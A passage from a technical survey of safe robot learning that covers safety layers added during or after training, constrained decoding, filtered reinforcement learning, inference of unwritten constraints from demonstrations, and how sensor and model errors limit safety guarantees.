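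A count of violations is never negative, unlike the learned costs in *Safe RLHF*. If every run with a violation has a count of at least 1 and the average count across all runs is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of runs contain a violation.

As in *Safe RLHF*, the average can be low even if the robot always gets a rare kind of task wrong. The limit also may not hold in a kitchen that differs from the simulated ones, or after further training of the policy.

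### What holds whatever the weights have learned

Suppose someone replaced a policy's trained weights with random numbers. A network that had passed a verifier would lose its certificate, because the proof applied only to the old weights. A policy trained on disturbed demonstrations or with a limit on average cost would lose whatever safety it had learned. The robot with a mask would wander without completing its task but would still never charge while wet. A projection layer would still return permitted outputs, and a barrier layer would still keep the robot away from the wall, provided that its equations, its obstacle positions and the cap on p did not depend on the lost weights.

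This is the closest that neural policies come to constrained merging, whose proof holds for every statistical test and any number of demonstrations. In both cases, the constraint holds because of how the model is designed, so the robot obeys the rule even if poor training makes it useless.

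## Training a neural policy with its safety layer, or adding the layer afterwards

A correctly built mask, projection or barrier layer keeps a robot within its safety rule whether the network trains with the layer or gets it only at deployment. As with automata, the timing affects how well the robot does its task. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) train simulated drivers to imitate real ones, and prove that adding the layer only after training can make the imitation error grow much faster as the drive gets longer.

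### Finding safe actions with fallback manoeuvres

Geiger and Straehle call an action safe if the car can still avoid every collision after taking it, however the other drivers behave. Their method can't check every possible future, so it checks a few fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency brake or a swerve. It compares the car's path during each manoeuvre with the area every other car could reach given its maximum speed and acceleration. If at least one manoeuvre stays clear of these areas and the road's edge, the action is safe. The action's margin is the smallest gap during the best manoeuvre.

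This tests one action at a time, but an acceleration can take infinitely many values. The program therefore uses Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. If the margin changes by at most L times the change in the action, then every action within m/L of an action with margin m is also safe. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 2, all accelerations within 0.3 of the tested one are safe.

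Geiger and Straehle prove that L can be set to

α × max(1, β^T),

where α limits how fast the distance to danger changes with the cars' positions, β limits how fast the next state changes with the current state or action, and T is the number of steps ahead. This can become very large. With α = 2, β = 1.1 and 50 steps, L is about 235, and a margin of 0.6 covers only changes of up to 0.0026.

The program divides the possible accelerations, along and across the road, into a grid of about 100 boxes. It tests the centre of each box and accepts the box if the margin covers all of it. If no box passes, the car carries out the fallback manoeuvre it stored at the previous step, so a car that starts with a safe action always has another.

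### A layer that training can pass through

The network outputs an acceleration. If the acceleration lies in a safe box, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shifts it to the same relative position in the nearest safe box.

The shift suits the training method better than a projection would, although it looks cruder. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy drives in a simulator while a second network learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrators'. Training then makes the policy's more convincing actions more probable, which requires a formula for the probability density of each action. A projection would move a whole region of unsafe actions onto the boundary of the safe set, where they would no longer have an ordinary density.

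Suppose that actions range from 0 to 4 in boxes of width 1, and that only the first two boxes are safe. The layer shifts 2.3 and 3.3 to 1.3. If the network proposes actions with density p, the density of 1.3 after the layer is

p(1.3) + p(2.3) + p(3.3).

If the boxes differ in size, each term also needs a scaling factor. The sum has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, so training can account for the layer's corrections when adjusting the network. However, the output jumps at the edges of some boxes, which may complicate training.

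### Why the error can grow with the square of the horizon

The theorem compares two drivers over a horizon of T steps. It assumes finitely many states and actions, demonstrators who always act safely, and a layer that changes only actions the demonstrators never take. Each state has a cost of at most C by the demonstrators' unknown standards.

Let ε be the total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrators' behaviour, which is half the sum of the differences in how often each pair of state and action occurs. If the layer is present in both training and use, and training achieves a distance of ε, the imitator's total cost differs from the demonstrators' by at most

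2εTC.

If training achieves ε without the layer and the designer adds it afterwards, the limit is

(4ε/ν)T²C,

where ν is the smallest share of time that the demonstrators spend in any state they visit. This second result also requires the imitator to visit all those states before it receives the layer.

The first limit is linear because ε describes the policy that will actually run. On average, each step adds at most 2εC to the difference in cost. In the second case, ε describes a policy that nobody will run, so the argument needs more steps:

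1. In the states that the demonstrators visit, the imitator's choices differ from theirs by at most 4ε/ν. The layer cannot increase this difference, because it only redistributes actions that the demonstrators never take.
2. Each choice can therefore add up to 4ε/ν to the difference between where the imitator is likely to be and where a demonstrator would be.
3. Once the layer has changed the imitator's route, nothing it learned has to bring it back. After t steps the difference may have reached t × 4ε/ν.
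4. Adding up these differences over T steps gives a total that grows with T².

Geiger and Straehle also construct a case in which the error does grow this way. A demonstrator keeps a constant distance from the car ahead. The imitator does the same, except that with a small probability δ at each step it speeds up by mistake. Without a safety layer, it gets too close, drops back, and is back at the original distance after three steps. The layer forbids getting too close, and the only safe action left is to pull onto the hard shoulder. The imitator never drove there in training and has not learned to leave, so it stays there for the rest of the run.

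With δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.004, and the expected number of steps away from the demonstrator's position is:

| Horizon | No layer | Layer added afterwards | Limit with the layer in training, same ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 200 steps | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 3.0 | 368 | 8.0 |

When the safety layer is added after training, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the driving policy's error. The growth slows only once the policy is likely to have driven onto the shoulder already.

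This is a worst case. If the shoulder led straight back to the road, or the imitator had learned from other demonstrations how to leave it, adding the safety layer after training would do little harm.

The last column also assumes that training with the layer achieves the same ε, which is impossible if the layer forbids something the demonstrators do. If forbidden actions make up 5% of their behaviour, ε is at least 0.05 however long training lasts. Real drivers do not assume that everyone around them will behave as badly as possible, so a layer built on that assumption may well forbid some of the drivers' actions.

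Training with the layer helps mainly because GAIL lets the policy practise in a simulator. When the layer sends the car onto the shoulder, the policy can learn to return or to avoid the mistake that led there. Behaviour cloning trains only on recorded states, so if no demonstrator used the shoulder, a network cloned with the layer in place would get no practice at leaving it either.

### The driving experiment

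Geiger and Straehle tested the method on about 1,500 car journeys that drones had filmed over a straight section of highway. In each test they replaced one driver with a learned policy and replayed the other cars from the recording. They measured how far the simulated car was from the real one, on average and at the end of four seconds, and how often it crashed or left the road. These are the results for the more flexible of their two types of network:

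| Method | Average error | Final error | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.44 | 1.22 | 11% |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 1.50 | 11% |
| Layer added afterwards | 0.59 | 1.72 | 0% |
| Layer in training and use | 0.57 | 1.68 | 0% |

Both ways of using the layer prevented every crash, whereas a penalty in the reward did not reduce crashes overall. The layer made the imitation less accurate, but when it was added made little difference. It raised the average error by 0.15 when added after training and by 0.13 when present throughout training. Geiger and Straehle describe this gap as "rather narrow", and without error bars it could be due to chance. With the simpler type of network, the two average errors were equal after rounding.

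The theorem concerns growing horizons, and four seconds may be too short for errors to build up. The other cars also could not react to the simulated one, and the researchers removed any vehicle once it was behind. The experiment therefore shows that adding the safety layer after training does little harm over a few seconds of highway driving, but it provides almost no evidence about a ten-minute drive.

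Including the safety layer during training also has a drawback, because the layer is slow to compute. Finding the safe boxes for a single state took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a million simulated steps would take about 17 days. Adding the layer afterwards avoids this delay during training, though the layer still has to run whenever the policy is used.

### Braking along the intended path

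Developers of large robot models often have to add the safety layer after training, because they start with a trained network and demonstrations recorded without one. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety filter that could be added to such a network without badly degrading its performance. They worked with diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a short sequence of actions over several passes.

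Many filters keep a robot arm away from a person by moving it aside. The camera then shows the network a position that no demonstration contained, and its next actions become unpredictable. This is the hard shoulder problem again. Römer and colleagues avoid it by changing only the arm's speed:

1. Turn the network's actions into a path, and plan the fastest motion along it that the joints allow.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, calculate everywhere the person could be while the arm takes its next small step and then brakes to a halt.
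3. If the arm would stop before any contact, take the step. Otherwise carry out the braking motion from the last check that passed.

For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the check limits the energy of the impact instead. The network's inputs include camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

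In one test, a real robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. The arm completed 77% of its runs without a filter, 80% with the braking filter, and 43% with a barrier function that moved it aside. Every run without a filter broke the safety rule. Across all the real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 79% without a filter and 80% with the braking filter.

The difference was even larger in simulation. Over three tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm succeeded in 69% of runs with the braking filter and 4% with the barrier function. It succeeded in 70% with the same motion planner but no braking, so braking barely lowered the success rate. The planner lowered it more, since a more direct controller with no protection succeeded in 91% of runs.

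Geiger and Straehle hold the safety layer fixed and vary when the designer adds it. These results suggest that the kind of correction can matter more than when the layer is added. On the sorting task, switching the kind of correction changed the success rate by 37 percentage points without any retraining.

Braking works here because an arm, unlike an aircraft, is safe when it stops. The guarantee also requires limits on people's speed and on sensor error. The arm may wait forever in front of an obstacle that never moves. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to later work.

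### Learning where a policy can recover

A monitor can also learn from a policy's own failures which situations the policy can still handle. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built one for a robot with two tasks, picking up a sweet and picking up a sweet then putting it in a bowl. They made a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the trained policy in it about 500 times per task, moving the objects and disturbing the robot. About 40% of these runs failed.

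Each moment received a score based on whether the camera could see the object, whether the image resembled the training images, and whether the gripper was well placed for a grasp. A second network, Q, then learned to predict the lowest score the policy would reach from each state and action. If Q is negative for a proposed action, the monitor moves the action in small steps towards higher Q. Training also makes Q peak at actions from successful runs, so corrections lead back towards those actions.

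In 50 runs of each task on the real robot, with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs, and with the monitor it succeeded in all of them. (The 25.0% figure cannot be exact, since a quarter of 50 runs is 12.5.) The form of Q was important because a learned barrier function recognised unsafe states almost as well, but its output was so flat in the unsafe region that following its slope rescued only 6.9% of the actions.

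"Safe" here means that the robot will probably finish its task, which is a weaker claim than saying it will never break a written rule. Q wrongly approved 0.84% of cases, and Ahmed and Begum say that its assurance is empirical and holds only for conditions like those in the simulation. Still, the method gives a reason to add protection after training the policy. Q predicts what one particular policy will do next, so Q can be trained only after that policy is finished, and retraining the policy would make Q out of date.

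### Rules applied while a model generates its actions

Some large robot models choose actions one token at a time from a fixed list, as language models choose words, so a designer can apply a rule at each choice. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced SafeDec, which predicts where each candidate action would take the robot, checks the prediction against a rule in signal temporal logic (a temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance), and filters the candidates accordingly. The model needs no retraining. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues tested SafeDec on three pretrained navigation policies and report that it kept all three within their rules.

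A summary of the project, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, explains that a program can check a language model's grammar directly on the tokens, but a robot's rule applies to the states its actions lead to. SafeDec predicts these states with an approximate model of the robot's motion, and this is its weak point because the safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

Even with perfect predictions, filtering one token at a time can distort the model's probabilities, for the same reason that local renormalisation distorted the automaton's. Suppose a language model writes two-word commands for the robot, and a grammar permits only "cross carpet" and "drive home". The model starts with "cross" 90% of the time and almost always follows it with "water", and with "carpet" only 1% of the time. It starts with "drive" 10% of the time and follows it with "home" 90% of the time.

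| Command | Model alone | Masked word by word | Conditioned on the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross carpet | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| drive home | 9% | 10% | 91% |

The model assigns "drive home" ten times the probability of "cross carpet", but masking makes "cross carpet" nine times as likely as "drive home". This happens because the mask removes "water" only after the model has selected "cross".

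With an automaton, the designer can calculate in advance how likely each state is to lead to a permitted ending. A large model has no table of states, because its next choice depends on everything it has seen or produced so far. The designer has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, or train the model further on permitted commands so that it learns to begin with "drive".

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) tries to limit the distortion by making the smallest change to the model's action distribution that satisfies the rule to a chosen degree, and derives a formula for that change. But small changes at each step don't guarantee a small change overall. In the example, masking makes the smallest change to each word's distribution (measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence) that obeys the grammar, and still reverses the model's ranking of the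 outputs.

### Reinforcement learning behind a filter

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect safety filter does not limit how well such a policy can perform, though designers have long worried that a filter would. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

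The filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy performs as well with the filter as without it. Any other policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so its filtered version cannot do better than the best safe policy. If training with the filter comes within ε of the best score possible with it, the filtered policy is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

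Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before approving each action. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final policies trained with it scored at least as well as those trained without a filter. When the task was to drive fast around a circle inside walls, the policies trained with the filter also learned faster, probably because they spent less time hitting the walls. The filters were approximations, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

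They also cite earlier studies of policies that do not take their safety filter into account. Such a policy may keep outputting unsafe actions, and the robot then oscillates as the filter overrides them. One of these studies, *Safety Filtering While Training* by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, reports that training with the filter makes learning more efficient.

However, a policy that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. Training rewards the policy for the corrected action, so it does not teach the policy to stop proposing the unsafe one. The operator can then never remove the filter, and may have to retrain the policy if the safety rule becomes stricter.

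### Where networks differ from automata

In published experiments on learning automata and on imitating drivers, enforcing the safety constraints during learning gave results at least as accurate as enforcing them afterwards, and both approaches prevented violations. The difference in accuracy was large for automata when the learner merged states too readily, but tiny for highway driving.

The gap also has different causes in automata and networks. A filtered automaton loses accuracy because of pooled counts, and recounting the demonstrations can recover much of it. A filtered network fails because the filter takes the robot to places the demonstrators never went, such as the hard shoulder, and recounting the old data cannot teach it how to leave them. It needs new demonstrations, practice in a simulator, or a filter that keeps the robot in situations the demonstrations cover.

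The theorem of Oh and colleagues helps to explain when early enforcement is harmful. Their filter blocks only unsafe behaviour, whereas label matching blocks some harmless merges and a worst-case driving layer blocks some harmless manoeuvres. In the latter two cases, the learner may lose behaviour that the rule allows, and relaxing the restriction after training cannot restore it.

The experiment most relevant to the theorem would vary both when the layer is added and how long the task lasts. Geiger and Straehle varied the timing but measured only four seconds. Römer and colleagues and Ahmed and Begum added protection only to finished policies, while Oh and colleagues did not test a filter added only at deployment. A useful trial would compare three learners with the same network and demonstrations: one that trains with the layer, one that receives it afterwards, and one that receives it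 afterwards and then practises with it briefly in a simulator. Each would run for seconds, minutes and hours, with both a braking layer and a swerving layer. If the brief practice closed most of the gap between the first two learners, developers could keep their expensive pretrained models and still avoid errors that grow with the square of the horizon.

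## Whether the constraint, the demonstrations and the labels can be trusted

The proof that constrained merging is safe relies on three assumptions, any of which can fail in practice: the rule describes the real danger, every demonstrator obeyed it, and each recorded symbol matches what happened. Masks and shields can work even if some demonstrators broke the rule, but they also need the rule and the symbols to be correct.

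### Rules that nobody has written down

A hand-written formula can fail to express what its author intended. In one experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, a robot arm pours three liquors into a shaker, and the third must come last. They write this as G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)), which means that neither of the first two may be poured in the step right after the third. If the robot pours nothing in some steps, it could pour the third liquor, wait one step and then pour the first without violating the formula. The learner would then guarantee a weaker rule than the one intended.

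People also follow many rules that they never write down. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a designer who rewards a self-driving car for short journeys. A human driver with the same goal also knows not to endanger passers-by. The designer would have to think of all such rules before writing them down, but recordings of a good driver already reflect them.

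In their main illustration, the shorter of two bridges has a lion on it, but the simulator contains no lion. A robot trained in the simulator takes the shorter bridge and gets eaten. If it had seen an expert take the longer bridge, it could have inferred that something was wrong with the shorter one, without knowing about lions. Anwar and colleagues add that the task is often easy to write as a reward, but the prohibitions are hard to specify. Many prohibitions, such as speed limits, also apply to every vehicle, so a constraint learned from one robot could protect others.

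### Inferring a constraint from a shortcut not taken

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Its inputs are the demonstrations, the physically possible traces and the reward R that the demonstrators assign to each trace. The probability of a trace is proportional to e^R. A constraint rules out some traces, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The algorithm looks for the constraint that rules out the traces with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

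Suppose nobody has written down the charging rule, and the robot loses one point per step. A robot that drives into a puddle can finish with "w g", which scores −2, or "w c g", which scores −3. Without a rule, the demonstrators would choose the shorter trace 73% of the time. All four who entered water chose the longer one, which would happen with probability 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%. If a rule forbids charging while wet, only "w c g" remains and the probability is 1. The rule makes these four demonstrations 191 times as likely.

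ALERGIA could not have inferred this from the same traces, because it does not assume that the demonstrators would have taken the shorter route if they could.

The algorithm also needs a limit on which constraints it may consider. If it can forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit is always to forbid everything no demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature (such as "charging while wet"), and stop when the next one would hardly improve the fit.

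Sixteen volunteers tested the algorithm by walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but marked only some of the obstacle's cells and also marked three free cells. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and nobody would have made that move anyway. This omission is harmless unless someone gives the robot a goal in the other direction.

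Anwar and colleagues extended the method to robots with too many states to list. They train a network to score each state and action between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for allowed. The program alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Raise the network's scores for what the expert did and lower them for what the policy did.

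The network never outputs exactly 1, so a hard constraint would rule out every policy. During training, Anwar and colleagues instead require the policy's expected cost to stay below a small number.

In experiments, a simulated four-legged robot learned from an expert not to move backwards past a certain line. The learned constraint also worked for a simpler robot and for a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the rule.

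People cannot easily check a network's scores, so other researchers learn rules in a readable form. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a program that inferred which part of a map experts avoided and expressed it as the rule "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6". The area shared by this region and the real one was 0.86 of the total area the two cover. Anyone with the map can see roughly what such a rule forbids and where it is wrong.

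*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns several small automata and accepts a trace only if all of them accept it. In one of the paper's tasks, which resembles the charging rule, an agent that touches one colour must touch another before it reaches its goal. The small automata matched this task exactly, while a single automaton from earlier work on the same example had allowed a sequence of visits that the task rules out. The two methods differ mainly in which automata they treat as simple, so a learned rule depends on the method's assumptions as well as on the demonstrators.

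### Forbidden or merely avoided

The four demonstrators may have crossed the carpet because it cleans the wheels, if this was worth five points to them. Each would then choose "w c g" 98% of the time even without a rule, and all four would do so with a probability of 93%. Four demonstrations are too few to distinguish this preference from a prohibition. It would take about 165 demonstrations without a wet charge to favour the rule by 20 to 1.

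The difference matters when the robot moves to another building. If the nearest carpet is far away, a robot that merely prefers carpets will charge while wet.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption and a second one, that the demonstrations never violate the constraints. If a demonstrator takes a detour to keep its wheels clean, and the assumed reward leaves out the value of clean wheels, the algorithm will explain the detour with a prohibition that does not exist.

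A well-chosen demonstration can provide more evidence than a hundred ordinary ones. If the operators place the robot where crossing a carpet takes ten extra steps instead of one, demonstrators with a five-point preference would charge wet 99.3% of the time. A single demonstration of the detour would then favour the rule over the preference by about 149 to 1. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this by choosing start and goal states that should produce informative demonstrations.

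However, a preference worth 15 points would still explain the long detour. Demonstrations can show that people will accept a certain loss to avoid something, but not that they would avoid it however large the loss.

Even if demonstrators strictly obey a rule, their behaviour does not show which states are failures and which only lead to failure, because a careful demonstrator avoids both equally strictly. For example, a robot that is four metres from a wall and needs 4.5 metres to stop has not crashed yet but certainly will, so a careful demonstrator avoids that state as well as the crash.

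Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the best policies are the same whether the constraint forbids only failures or also every state from which failure is inevitable, so no safe demonstration can distinguish the two constraints. They also prove that an idealised learning algorithm recovers the broader constraint.

This helps if the same robot will use the constraint, because the constraint already excludes the dead-end states that a designer would otherwise have to rule out. It also suits barrier functions, which have to keep a robot out of such states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to train barrier functions.

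The larger set can be dangerous for a different robot. If the demonstrators' robot has stronger brakes and can stop from the same speed in 1.5 metres, the learned constraint treats that speed as safe two metres from the wall, where a robot with the weaker brakes would crash. Anwar and colleagues' transfer experiments may have avoided this problem because their constraint concerned only the robot's position.

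### Learning from the routes that experts refused

Some methods for inferring constraints let a robot explore and break rules during training, or need recordings of policies that may have broken them. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, presented a method that uses only safe demonstrations:

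1. Learn from the demonstrations how the robot moves.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, change its actions at random, and simulate the result.
3. Keep the simulated stretches that score better than the expert's own, including an estimate of what follows.
4. Train a network to treat these stretches as forbidden and the demonstrations as permitted.

If the expert took the best permitted route, any better route must break the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes a perfect expert and exact knowledge of the robot's motion, but Zhang and colleagues don't expect either assumption to hold exactly. The proof also doesn't identify which step breaks the constraint, so the training raises the average score of the whole stretch.

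In four simulated mazes, the learned and real forbidden areas overlapped by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method, which also had potentially unsafe data. The researchers marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so this test measures how well the network ranks positions more than how well it finds the right boundary.

Robots that planned with the learned constraint spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, depending on the maze, compared with 14% to 21% with the earlier method. Even with the true constraint, they spent up to 6% of their time there, because they sometimes cut across corners. In a harder test with a simulated four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in every 1,000, a substantial improvement but still too many for an operator to call the robot safe.

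The direction of an error in a learned constraint matters as much as its size. When Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a line the four-legged robot must not retreat behind, their program placed the line at −2.05 instead of −3, so the robot would lose some room but would not cross the real line. The earlier method placed the line at −3.99, which would let the robot go well past the real one.

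Constrained merging guarantees that the automaton obeys the constraint it is given, but if that constraint was learned, there is only statistical evidence that the automaton will also obey the real one. Learned constraints are therefore probably most useful as suggestions for a person to confirm, like the train rule that Damas and colleagues' software proposed, which is practical when the rules are readable. Once the operators have confirmed a rule, the guarantee depends on their judgement, as it does for any rule they write themselves.

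### One demonstration that breaks the rule

Suppose the operators have written down the charging rule, and an eleventh demonstration, "w g", is added to the original ten. The safety automaton has no label for the demonstration's last node, so constrained merging cannot begin.

The operators can drop the demonstration, cut it short or repair it. The table shows what ALERGIA learns under the rule in each case, with a = 0.05 as before:

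| Treatment of "w g" | Probability of entering water from the start state | Runs that end in a puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 4/14 = 0.29 | none |
| Cut it to "w" and count the run as finished | 5/15 = 0.33 | 9% |
| Cut it to "w" and count the run as unfinished | 5/15 = 0.33 | none |
| Change it to "w c g" | 5/16 = 0.31 | none |
| Change it to "g" | 4/15 = 0.27 | none |

All five automata obey the rule. Dropping the demonstration is simplest, and it loses little data if the trace is short. But always deleting failures makes risky routes look safer than they are. One of the five demonstrators who entered water charged while wet, and after the deletion, everyone who entered water appears to have dried off before charging. Zhou and Li's learner did badly on a sample like this, in which nobody had recorded the expert's failures.

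Cutting the trace is better if a long demonstration goes wrong only near its end. The learner should count the step into the water but not treat the cut as a stop, or it will learn that stopping in the water counts as success. Some nodes may then lie only on unfinished traces and have no path to an accepting state, so the designer has to trim them.

Repairing a demonstration involves guesswork. Adding one symbol to "w g" gives "w c g" and removing one gives "g", and these two repairs shift the learned preferences in opposite directions. Neither describes what the demonstrator did, and the building may not have had a carpet there. Repair makes sense mainly if a video shows that the robot crossed a carpet and the sensor missed it.

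The operators should also ask whether the rule is wrong, since this charger may be waterproof. If engineers wrote the rule because water damages the charger, one violation is weak evidence against it. If the rule came from demonstrations, the same violation matters much more. Under the scores used earlier, and allowing demonstrators to slip 1% of the time, the first four wet runs favour the rule by 184 to 1. Adding "w g" reduces this to 2.5 to 1. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm makes no allowance for slips, so after one violation it could not infer the rule.

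Baert and colleagues designed their method to tolerate some violations, and tested it by mixing in agents that ignored the constraint:

| Demonstrations from disobedient agents | Learned rule for the forbidden area | Overlap with the real area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

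They conclude that the method copes with up to 20%. At 20%, the rule forbids more than it did with clean data, which leaves the agent less freedom. At 30%, it forbids much less, so the agent could enter areas that are off limits. These results come from one simple map, but they suggest that an operator cannot assume that errors will make a learned rule too strict rather than too lenient.

### When the symbols are wrong

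The safety proof applies to the symbols a sensor produces. Suppose the robot drives out of a puddle and its sensor reports carpet although the floor is still wet. The automaton returns to its dry state and lets the robot charge. The log shows "w c g", which obeys the rule, but the charger gets wet.

The automaton that ALERGIA learned from ten demonstrations under the rule includes water in about 29% of its runs. If one in a hundred carpet readings after water is false, the last carpet reading before the charge is false in 1% of those runs. The robot would then charge while wet in about 0.29% of all runs, or about once a year if it charges daily.

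The opposite error, reporting water on a dry floor, does no harm because it only makes the robot cross a carpet unnecessarily. The designer can therefore have the system report carpet only when two sensors agree. If their errors are independent and each is wrong 1% of the time, the robot will charge while wet a hundred times less often. But two cameras in the same bad light may fail together, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

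Even a correct reading of "c" can be misleading, because the rule uses it to mean that the robot is dry, and a carpet that ten wet robots have just crossed may not dry the next one. This is a fault in the abstraction, the simplified description of the world that the symbols depend on.

Watanabe and colleagues divide the robot's surroundings into a finite number of positions, and a labelling function lists which statements are true at each, such as "coral" or "fish". The automaton reads the label of the position where a move ends. In one of their examples a vehicle may move three cells at a time, so a designer using such moves must make sure that the vehicle cannot pass through water during a move.

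The abstraction also determines what counts as a step. Watanabe and colleagues let the robot and its surroundings take turns, although in reality both may move at once, and the automaton reads a label after every turn. A vehicle that enters a reef is still there after the fish have moved, so the automaton reads "coral" twice. If a rule required the vehicle to leave within one step, it could never enter a reef. This mismatch is safe, but if the charging robot's demonstrations contain one symbol per movement and its planner reads two, "w c g" becomes "w w c c g g", which the learned automaton rejects.

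### Planning against surroundings that move

Because the robot and its surroundings take turns, the planner can treat the surroundings as an opponent. It searches for a strategy, which tells the robot what to do after every possible history, by working backwards from the positions where the task is complete. At each step, it picks the best available move if it is the robot's turn, and otherwise assumes the surroundings will make the move that is worst for the robot.

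There may be no single best strategy, because saving energy can mean departing from the demonstrators' preferences. The planner therefore computes the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which neither the energy cost nor the preference cost can fall without raising the other. In the example with a pedestrian, one strategy guarantees at most 47 for energy and 5.24 for preference, and another guarantees at most 12 for energy and 15.39 for preference. Under either strategy, the car reaches the charger, obeys the rule and stays within that strategy's limits for any pedestrian behavior the model allows.

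Watanabe and colleagues also simulated 1,000 plays of the underwater task, in which the fish followed random strategies. The vehicle completed every play within the predicted costs. This is a useful check for programming errors, but it does not test the model, because the simulated fish could make only the moves in the model.

The guarantee depends on what those moves are. The pedestrian can walk only in the top two rows of the map. In the cocktail experiment, a person may borrow each bottle at most once, may not borrow one while the robot is holding a bottle, and must return it within two robot actions. The robot's strategy accounts for this borrowing, and in one play the robot moved a bottle closer in case the person borrowed another. If the person keeps a bottle for longer than two robot actions, the robot is no longer guaranteed to finish the drink.

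### How accurate the model has to be

AI safety researchers disagree about whether guarantees proved relative to a model can protect people from systems that act in the open world. The main objection is that nobody can model a kitchen or a street accurately enough, let alone a whole society. If the model differs from the real world, the proof may make operators overconfident.

An inaccurate model can still support a safety proof, provided it includes everything that can really happen. It may include impossible events as well. This requirement is the simulation relation again, with the real surroundings in place of the learned automaton and the model in place of the safety automaton. If the model can match every real move and the labels are right, a strategy that is safe against all the model's moves is also safe in reality. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each move is.

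Allowing the environment more moves in the model makes tasks harder to guarantee. If the person in the cocktail experiment may keep a bottle forever, no strategy can guarantee a finished drink. A strategy can still guarantee that the robot never pours in the wrong order, because the robot can wait. Safety can therefore be guaranteed even under a very pessimistic model if doing nothing is safe. An aircraft cannot wait, so its designers need tighter and more accurate limits on what may happen.

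The objection is harder to answer when the model has no symbol for what changed. If someone refills the first bottle with bleach, the position in the game stays the same, and the robot pours the bleach in the correct order. Adding moves to the model does not help unless the designer thinks to include a symbol for the bottle's contents. A monitor that stops the robot after any unpredicted move would detect a bottle that came back late, but not one with the wrong contents.

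A conditional guarantee can still reduce testing. If the proof is correct, the robot breaks the rule only when at least one assumption fails, so the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the assumptions' failure probabilities. An engineer can test a carpet sensor on wet floors thousands of times in a laboratory. Without the proof, the operators would need about 3,000 charges in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one charge in 1,000 breaks the rule, which would take more than eight years for a robot that charges once a day.

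This argument requires a complete list of testable assumptions. The list is short for a robot with three symbols and one charger. But nobody knows how to list every way a response could do harm when a language model talks to millions of people, so the objection remains unanswered for language models.
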